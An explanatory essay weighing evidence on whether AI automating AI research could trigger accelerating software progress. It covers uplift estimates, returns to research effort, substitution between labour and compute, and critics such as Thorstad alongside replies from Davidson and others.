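Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate coding's effect on research without relying on self-reported productivity. He starts from Anthropic's figure of 8 times as much code per person and assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If AI helps with nothing else and σ between code and other work is 1, their research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

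A different σ hardly changes this estimate. If σ is 0.5, extra code is of limited use without more of everything else, so researchers would spend less of their time coding. They would produce 8 times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding 23 times as productive. If σ is 2, they would spend more of their time coding, and AI would need to make each hour only about 5 times as productive for the same increase in code. Research output rises by a factor of 2.7 to 2.9 in both cases.

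Kwa's calculation also gives a reason to doubt that σ is 0. If it were, every piece of research would need a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Instant coding would then free only the half of the day that researchers used to spend coding, so they could do twice as much other work and use twice as much code, not 8 times as much. Kwa concludes that σ between coding and other research work is probably at least 0.5.

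But this inference assumes that people write code only when it is worth their time, and Kwa gives several reasons to doubt that. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. People using AI may also write code that is barely useful or just fun to produce. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long, for example, and AI speeds up the writing of unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between about 1.8x and 2.1x. *My picture of the present in AI* adds that AI-written code tends to be sloppier and that often nobody fully understands it, although this matters less in small, self-contained experiments. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

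AI progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' work, so making researchers 2.5 times as productive would speed it up by less than 2.5 times. Kwa thinks researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research guesses about 5 times, and Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed.

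METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A small team had access to internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

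METR's team tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is close to the 1.77 from Kwa's simplest calculation, but both numbers are too rough for the agreement to mean much. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

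Anthropic's position was less clear than its public statements suggested. In its public risk report in August, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company called a speed-up above 2 plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research in July.

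Doubling the pace compresses two years of progress into one, which is far from an intelligence explosion. The doubling also happened while Anthropic was adding chips, so it doesn't show that software progress could keep accelerating without more of them.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Many models of the feedback loop treat research labour as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli considers this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

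Tadepalli's model instead separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The model holds the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed.

Neither kind of improvement is enough alone. If AI becomes more efficient but can't do new kinds of task, the human tasks hold everything back, as in the project that still needs 20 days of human work. If AI learns new tasks but becomes no more efficient, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more of them. An explosion therefore requires both of these returns to exceed 1:

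- **Efficiency return:** how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. This is r from the earlier model, applied to the cost of running AI.
- **Capability return:** how many times the cap on research doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

Tadepalli estimates them from six inputs. Three are rates of growth, which appear here as doublings per year.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Main basis |
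|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 1.33 | 0.6–2.9 | Falling cost of a fixed level of performance |
| Growth in research input | 1.24 | 0.9–1.7 | Staff numbers at leading AI companies |
| Growth in time horizon | 2.8 | 2.3–3.4 | METR's trend since 2023 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 46% | 31–71% | Estimates that separate software from computing power |
| Task-length index, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Human times on 96 METR tasks |
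| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | GATE |

The efficiency return is the first rate divided by the second, or 1.07. The capability return takes more steps, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks on which to count the automated ones. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. The index k describes how quickly the amount of work thins out as tasks get longer. At 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that humans still do. Since the model holds chips fixed, only the part of horizon growth that comes from software counts:

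capability return = (k × software share × horizon growth) ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth in research input)

This gives 3.45. With σ = 0, it would be about 1.35, so at the baseline the capability condition holds even without substitution between tasks.

That result depends heavily on METR's tasks being representative of research at an AI company, and Anthropic's figures give some reason to doubt that they are. At Tadepalli's baseline, the work left to humans should shrink by about two-thirds in five months. On Anthropic's measure, it shrank by about a quarter between March and August 2026, from 99% to 74%. If that slower pace continued and the other inputs stayed the same, the capability return would be close to 1. This comparison is loose because Anthropic counts only work that needs almost no supervision, and AI may be able to do more than that.

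Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times. The efficiency return fell between 0.45 and 2.52 in 95% of the draws, and the capability return between 0.60 and 8.22. Both returns exceeded 1, producing an explosion, in 49% of draws. Only the capability return exceeded 1 in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%.

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Different ranges would give a different share. The data are noisy, come from different periods and describe past AI development rather than current systems. The calculation also assumes that the model is right.

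A more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. The growth rate of efficiency is also the most important unknown. When draws are ranked by that rate, none in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. The four estimates of the rate that Tadepalli combines range from about 9% a year to more than tripling each year.

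The model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the chips used to train new models and run experiments, although Tadepalli calls experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Including those chips could make an explosion less likely. Correcting other omissions may make one more likely. The model treats AI with better research judgement than any human as only more efficient at that task, and it never reaches full automation, which some experts expect within a few years.

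### How near the threshold is

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, July 2026) approaches the same problem through the overall strength of the feedback from better AI to faster AI progress. In a note for METR, two of the paper's nine authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, say they avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it to mean any feedback at all, some mean feedback strong enough for super-exponential growth, and others mean AI that improves itself without humans. The paper's threshold is the point at which feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

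Citing this work, Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold, but gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. Nobody has measured the remaining gap precisely. Whitfill and Cunningham describe the paper's estimates as "very loose" and a first draft. A better estimate would require AI companies to reveal how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

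Whitfill and Cunningham also list ways an acceleration could stall after it began, including shortages of data or computing power and AI that improves at research but not at much else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They think the most uncertain link in the loop is how much a more capable AI would help researchers find better algorithms faster.

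## Second premise: research gains outpace the growing difficulty of new ideas

Most technologies need more and more research to keep improving at the same pace. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues documented this in 2020 for fields including farming, medicine and computer chips. One of their cases is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad (2024) notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the doubling continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept raising its research effort, while progress per unit of research fell eighteen-fold. US regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s.

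Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove this problem, because the difficulty comes from the ideas that remain.

But more efficient AI software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, whereas a better drug doesn't produce more chemists. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double AI's efficiency, after which the same chips can run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates.

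This premise depends on whether the number of papers needed more than doubles each time the workforce doubles. Ideas get harder to find whether that number triples or grows 1.5-fold, but returns to research effort, r, are about 0.6 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

### Estimating r from past growth

When efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for years, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For Moore's law, chip density doubled every two years for 43 years, which is about 21 doublings. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21 by 4.2 gives an r of 5.

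Chip density, one of the best-known examples of ideas getting harder to find, has an r far above 1. Its growth didn't become explosive because denser chips don't supply more chip designers. Research effort grew 18-fold while density grew millions of times. If the research workforce had grown in proportion to density, progress in chips would have kept accelerating.

An r of 5 for chips doesn't apply directly to AI software. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's measure of research effort is spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Adding only researchers, as a software intelligence explosion would, gives a lower r.

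Chips are also an unusually favourable case. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 0.32, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that a replication produced 0.25. With an r of 0.32, doubling research effort raises productivity by only about 25%.

### Estimates for software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for several kinds of software. Its best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes and record how much each one improves the program's play. The paper measures research effort by the number of tests and converts the improvements into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. The resulting estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly too low for acceleration but doesn't rule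 it out.

They had much less data on computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. For each, they had only an average rate of improvement in efficiency and a count of the people publishing in the field, so they started from a broad range of possible values and updated it with a single data point. All four central estimates were above 1, but none by a statistically significant margin.

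In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, again using the number of authors to approximate research effort. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. The range for reinforcement learning is the widest, from 0.38 to 2.71.

| Field and year of estimate | Central r | 90% range | Measure of research effort |
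|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess, 2024 | 0.83 | 0.58–1.08 | Tests of changes to Stockfish |
| Computer vision, 2024 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Number of authors |
| Computer vision, 2025 | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Number of authors |
| Language models, 2025 | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Number of authors |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Language models also resemble the systems that would do AI research much more than chess programs do. But the chess data are far more detailed, and Epoch AI gives them more weight than the estimates for the other fields in the 2024 study. Readers will therefore expect acceleration if they care most about relevance, but lean slightly against it if they care most about data quality.

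Most such estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools and instructions, and count gains in efficiency but not new abilities. Forethought thinks that accounting for each omission could double r, and puts it at roughly 1 to 4. It then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, and a software intelligence explosion would happen without that growth.

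These adjustments are judgements as large as the differences between the estimates. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, and Tom Houlden chose a central value of 1.2 for a later model, while Tadepalli arrived at 1.07 for the efficiency of running AI.

### Ten times the pace in 18 months

Chan and colleagues calculated what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would imply if AI did all AI research. Averaged over the three fields, λ (how much extra researchers help) is 1.40 and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

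They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how quickly better software alone is reducing the computing power needed for training. The pace would rise tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, which would take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This result requires full automation, enough computing power and data, and a research workforce that grows in proportion to software quality. The returns to research must also stay constant while software becomes about 360 times as good. The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any immediate speedup when millions of AI researchers begin work.

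Small changes to the inputs make a large difference. If λ were 1.11 instead of 1.40, r would fall from about 1.4 to 1.1. Progress would still accelerate, but the tenfold increase would take about five years, and software would have to become ten billion times as good along the way. Software probably cannot improve that much on fixed hardware.

λ matters even if r stays the same. Researchers can infer the ratio of λ to β from steady past growth, but not either number separately. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, yet Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort. If λ were 0.5 and r were still about 1.4, the tenfold increase would take nearly four years.

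### Counting research effort

All of these estimates depend on measuring how much research went into an improvement, which is often impossible to do well. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because the decline depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs, LEDs and much else. Language models raise the same problem because they build on work in other branches of AI, and a count of language researchers leaves out most of that work.

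The choice of whom to count as a researcher can raise or lower the estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues note that in a new field, a narrow count often grows faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller number. For the same progress, faster growth in research effort means a lower r.

Better statistics can't easily settle which count is right. Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of research effort explained progress significantly better than a model in which effort had no effect. Research obviously has an effect, but the data are too sparse to show which researchers were responsible. Ho and Whitfill therefore argue that the debate needs experiments.

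### How fast software is improving

Researchers also disagree about how fast efficiency grows, the other half of the ratio. The usual measure is how much less computing power it takes each year to train a model of a given ability. An article in Epoch AI's newsletter lists estimates for language models whose central values range from threefold to about twentyfold a year. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

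The estimates of r for language models rest on the assumption that efficiency improves only threefold each year. If it improved tenfold instead, efficiency would double about twice as often, and with the same growth in research effort, r would rise from 1.89 to about 4.

The range is so wide partly because companies often keep their training computation secret and partly because AI tests quickly become too easy to be useful. Comparing only a few models can produce absurd estimates. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, a model of similar ability, and took about a fifth as much computing power to train. At that rate, software would become more than 200 million times as efficient in a year.

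Public prices offer another way to estimate r. An informal analysis cited by Forethought found that the cost of running language models of equal performance had halved about every 3.6 months since November 2021, or fallen roughly tenfold each year. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research input, this would give an r of about 2.7. Prices also have the advantage of reflecting the cost of running AI, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips, whereas most estimates of r use the cost of training.

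But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, and neither would help a company whose stock of chips is fixed. Forethought thinks software accounts for most of the fall in the prices it examined. According to Chan and colleagues, the price of a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level and the test.

### Better algorithms or better data

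Much of what researchers measure as better algorithms may be better training data. GPT-2, from 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, have broadly similar designs. If software had improved tenfold every year, the newer model would have needed only about a millionth of the computing power to reach the same ability. The newsletter questions whether the differences in design could explain so large a gain.

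Over the same period, AI companies moved from raw web pages to filtered text, much of it written by other AI models, and now spend billions of dollars on data. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the computing power. The 3% figure overstates the saving because it leaves out the computing power used to train the larger model. Some of the remaining progress may come from a few innovations that help mainly at large scale.

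If data explains much of past progress, its effect on r after automation depends on whether AI can produce that data. An AI researcher can write programming exercises, attempt them and check the answers on the chips it already has, so for programming, better data works much like better algorithms. If better data requires human experts or laboratory measurements, an estimate of r that credits all past progress to researchers is too high. The newsletter's author suggests that better practice tasks alone might cause a software explosion, but came to consider one less likely after reviewing the evidence on software progress, mainly because so much of that progress may have depended on adding computing power.

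### Whether past returns would continue

Even a perfect estimate of past returns might not apply after automation. Researchers made their discoveries while computing power was growing quickly, so they could keep looking for easy improvements at model sizes nobody had tried. With a fixed stock of chips, these might run out sooner. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked the underlying equation mainly against growth of a few per cent a year, which is far slower than an intelligence explosion.

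Returns to research on algorithms have been uneven. Forethought cites a study of many algorithm families in which close to half showed essentially no improvement on large problems over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency every year or faster. AI has so far resembled the fast group. The study doesn't establish how long fast improvement lasts, but the large share of families with essentially no progress suggests that running out of good ideas is common.

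Future returns could also be higher than past ones. AI systems doing research might get more out of each experiment, find improvements that need no large experiments, or have insights that no number of mediocre researchers could match. The historical figures measure research done by humans, so they can't reflect these possibilities.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumption

Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. This is a stronger claim than a tenfold increase in pace. Accelerating growth rarely lasts, so he thinks the hypothesis starts out implausible and its defenders must provide strong evidence for it, rather than just show that it is possible or that a few considerations point towards it.

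His example is world population, which grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century. A 1960 model extrapolated the trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. But growth slowed, and by 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

*Rebooting the singularity*, a paper that Davidson co-wrote in response to Thorstad and other critics, distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. The weak version still needs evidence, but less than the strong one. A tenfold increase in pace requires r to stay well above 1 for only eight or nine doublings of software quality, and past data are a better guide to that than to growth over many orders of magnitude.

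Thorstad also argues that even slightly diminishing returns would add up to a severe slowdown over many rounds of self-improvement. But growth in the research workforce also compounds with each round. If each doubling of efficiency makes the next one 1.5 times as hard, then after ten doublings the next is about 58 times as hard as the first, but the same chips can run about 1,000 times as many AI researchers. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an explosion already include diminishing returns, so the dispute is about how fast returns diminish. The evidence on that is too weak to provide the strong proof he demands.

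Thorstad is more persuasive about Chalmers's appeal to Alan Turing as evidence against diminishing returns. Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so his success is weak evidence that such returns would last. Some of his contemporaries were probably more intelligent but much worse at designing computers, which weakens the link between intelligence and skill at design. Estimates of r avoid this second problem by measuring research and its results directly. They cover years of progress instead of one person's career, but they still come from early in the history of AI.

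Thorstad raises a similar objection to the argument of Nick Bostrom, who describes the growth of intelligence as the effort applied to a problem divided by its resistance. Bostrom suggests that resistance could be low just after the first success. For instance, engineers who had copied a human brain in software could quickly simplify the copy. Thorstad agrees that new technologies often improve quickly at first, but sees no reason to expect those gains to carry AI far beyond human level. The best reply to this objection is that a short burst could still matter a great deal if it began when AI was already as good as the best human researchers.

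Thorstad also cites bottlenecks and physical limits. Any step that AI can't speed up limits the speed of the whole process, as would work that only humans can do. This is a serious objection to endless acceleration, but not to a large one-off speed-up. He points out that transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, so chips can't keep shrinking. A software explosion wouldn't need smaller chips, although software must have limits of its own.

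His last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear improvements in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

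The loop doesn't require that, because better software can add AI researchers without making them more intelligent. The argument then depends on whether extra copies are as useful as extra people. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a critic objected that identical copies would share the same blind spots and that science depends on disagreement among people with different backgrounds. One of the paper's authors replied that copies could retrain in different specialities, and that a company also gets less from each additional human it hires, because the best candidates are limited.

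A fairly modest loss from duplicated work would change the outcome. If doubling the number of copies increased useful research effort by only 62%, an r of 1.4, estimated from human researchers, would fall to 0.98 after automation. Progress would gradually slow instead of accelerating.

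## Third premise: limited computing power does not stop the loop

A million copies of an AI researcher would still need computers to test their ideas, even if they never repeated one another's work. Nobody can reliably predict whether a new training method will help, so researchers train models with and without it and compare the results. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers might be waiting to run their experiments.

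Experiments already take up most of the chips that AI companies use for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of models it released. AI systems that do research also need chips, and those chips can't run experiments at the same time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, though from an unknown starting point.

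### How low the ceiling could be

The elasticity of substitution, σ, also describes how easily labour can replace computing power. Suppose that both matter equally today. The pace of software progress, relative to today's, is then

pace = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is computing power for research and L is research labour, and both equal 1 today. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If K stays at 1, the pace can never exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times today's.

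| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

A thousandfold increase in research labour is realistic if a leading company can replace thousands of human researchers with the AI equivalent of millions. If σ is 0.5, the company's research would go twice as fast, and adding more AI labour, however intelligent, would barely speed it up further. Research would go ten times as fast if σ is 0.83, and more AI labour could still speed it up.

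Nobody knows σ for AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, reports that estimates of σ between labour and capital elsewhere in the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87. These values put the ceiling between just under 2 and about 100. Epoch AI has used an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which puts the ceiling at 5 or 6.

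The equal weights are also an assumption. Davidson considers them less important than σ, but changing them can move the ceiling just as far. With σ at 0.83, giving computing power three-quarters of the weight lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 4, while giving it one quarter raises it to about 1,000.

A ceiling of 32 would still allow a dramatic burst of progress, but the burst would fade as ideas got harder to find. Suppose unlimited AI labour made progress 32 times as fast overnight, and each doubling of software efficiency then halved the pace, which is close to the rate Chan and colleagues used. If a doubling takes 4.5 months today, the next five would take a little over four months in total instead of nearly two years, and progress would then be back at its old pace.

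### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what σ means for a lasting acceleration on fixed chips:

- **σ above 1:** The condition is the familiar one, that returns to research effort, r, exceed 1.
- **σ equal to 1:** With equal weights, r has to exceed 2, because doubling the labour raises research effort by only about 41%.
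- **σ below 1:** Ideas have to get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion, so Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

They then estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The method assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of staff and computing power for the research they want to do. When chips get cheaper relative to pay, a company should buy many more chips per employee if the two are good substitutes, but hardly change the mix if they are poor ones.

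In the first model, the inputs to research are staff and raw computing power. The model gave a σ of 2.58, meaning that when pay rises 10% relative to the price of computing power, companies use about 28% more computing power per employee. At that value, labour could replace chips so easily that a shortage of chips wouldn't stop the loop.

The second model replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run. It estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

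The answer reverses because raw computing power got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of a calculation falls by 90% and the largest training runs grow a thousandfold. An experiment one-tenth the size of the largest run then costs 100 times as much as before. If pay only doubles, experiments have become 50 times as expensive relative to people, and a company that could use people instead would cut back on experiments. But the four companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power. This suggests they were taking advantage of lower prices if experiments of any size will do, but that they couldn't easily replace experiments with people if experiments have to grow with the largest models.

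The available data can't show which model is right. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that implies nine times as much spending on research as on training, although the two sources may define research differently.

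An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, because the method uses only changes over time. But a constant ratio also implies that each company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, and that number is an input to the second model. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Their first estimate is also uncertain, since a different way of pricing computing power lowered it to 0.89.

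Whitfill and Wu also contributed to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings "inconclusive" and suggests better tests. AI companies could randomly give some teams more staff and others more computing power, though this would be expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

### Innovations that pay off only at scale

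Computing power could also hold back progress after the experiments, because some discoveries help little unless they are used in a large training run. Epoch AI's newsletter describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. To reach the same performance, the transformer needed about a sixth as much computing power as the older design in a very small training run, and one twenty-sixth as much in a run 30 times as large.

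The total gain from the innovations in the study is more than 20,000-fold when extrapolated to the size of leading training runs. Most of it comes from two of them, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Much of the apparently steady progress may therefore come from a few old discoveries, whose benefit grew as companies trained larger models. With a fixed stock of chips, that benefit would stop growing, and estimates of r would be too high if they counted its past growth as the result of researchers' work.

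Scale also makes small experiments less informative. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good in small models but not in large ones. Other innovations only work in larger models. Training GPT-2 to reason, for example, would probably have been a waste of time.

The evidence for this bottleneck is suggestive but thin. Gundlach's largest experiments used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power of the training runs the results were extrapolated to. Epoch AI's newsletter also noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

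Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that past innovations also favour large scale because companies expected to have ever more chips and looked for methods that would use them well. In that case, the past would be a poor guide to what researchers could find if the stock of chips stopped growing, since they might then discover methods that nobody had a reason to look for before.

### Davidson's replies to the objection

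Davidson thinks that σ is probably higher in AI research than in the industries where economists have measured it. The economists' studies typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, while a software explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. The studies also tend to find higher values over longer periods, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. These differences are a good reason to doubt that ceilings estimated from manufacturing apply to AI research, but they aren't evidence that the ceiling in AI research is high.

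**Smaller experiments.** Researchers can test an idea in a small model and extrapolate the result to a large one. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. However, Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed reduction in experiment size doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because the number of experiments still stops growing. AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that ever smaller experiments were enough. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might learn to do it better. This reply is weakest for innovations that help only at large scale.

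When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. Software progress would then increase the number of experiments as well as the number of researchers. In the formula, K and L would both grow in proportion to efficiency, so the condition for acceleration would again be an r above 1, whatever the value of σ. This could fully answer the objection that limited computing power stops the loop.

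The premise fails if the useful experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, because more efficient software doesn't change how many experiments of that size a fixed stock of chips can run. Davidson replies that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, since the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If these experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed. This is a strong argument against a σ near zero, but it is weaker if much of the measured progress came from the larger training runs themselves.

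**Better choice of experiments.** AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, design them better and stop failures early. The gain from avoiding failures is limited. If one experiment in twenty now leads to an improvement, avoiding every failure would produce at most twenty times as many improvements from the same chips. Better ideas could also make each success more valuable, and that gain has no obvious limit.

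Some forecasters therefore treat coding and judgement differently. Computing power limits the value of coding, because code for an experiment is useless until a machine is free to run it. Better judgement about which experiments to run produces more progress from the same machines, so it can keep speeding up research even when every machine is busy. On this view, a rapid takeoff depends much more on how good AI's research judgement becomes than on how many AI programmers a company can run.

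There is very little data on how much judgement matters. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI progress would go if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, rather than its median one. Their median answer was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, and the survey can't show how quickly AI will acquire that judgement or how many experiments it would need to learn from.

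Some ways of improving AI need few large experiments, such as building better tools for an existing model or making better practice data. Davidson argues that only one such method has to keep working, and that AI researchers would concentrate on whichever needed the least computing power. This makes a complete halt less likely. But that method may yield only limited gains, and a company that had exhausted it would have to return to methods that need more computing power.

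Davidson finds it hard to believe that unlimited superintelligent researchers would hit a ceiling below ten times the pace of today's human researchers, and he is nearly as sceptical of a ceiling below 30 times. This is his main reason for putting σ between 0.83 and 1. He bases this view on conversations with AI researchers and his own sense of what abundant labour could achieve, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

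Within that range, Davidson expects computing power to make little difference until AI labour has grown more than a thousandfold. That seems optimistic, because at a thousandfold the table already shows a pace of 10 with σ at 0.83, compared with 32 with σ at 1. Both paces would be extraordinary, but a company at the lower one would need more than three times as long to make the same progress.

Davidson's overall forecast is closer to the sceptics' than his arguments suggest. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute for training could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Epoch AI's newsletter article predicts strong bottlenecks and puts the chance of much the same outcome at about 15%.

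### If chips do set the pace

In practice the stock of chips is growing. According to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months.

The maximum pace of progress rises in proportion to computing power, so 3.3 times the computing power allows 3.3 times the pace. Extra chips help much less if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, whose computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Money and politics could also slow the supply of chips. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

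AI could eventually speed up the supply of chips too. Forethought describes two slower loops that could take over if software progress stalled. In one, AI does the research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and TSMC, which makes them. In the other, AI and robots also mine the materials and build and run the factories. Its rough odds that progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated each loop set aside regulation and conflict:

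| Loop | Main delay | Odds for this loop alone | Odds combined with the loops above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: months | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and making the chips: many months | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | 80% | 90% |

The slower loops are more likely to keep accelerating because their returns diminish less. For chip technology, the historical r of about 5 would fall if only research labour grew, but Forethought thinks it would probably still exceed 1. For production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so even a small improvement in the robots would push r above 1, unless raw materials became much harder to extract.

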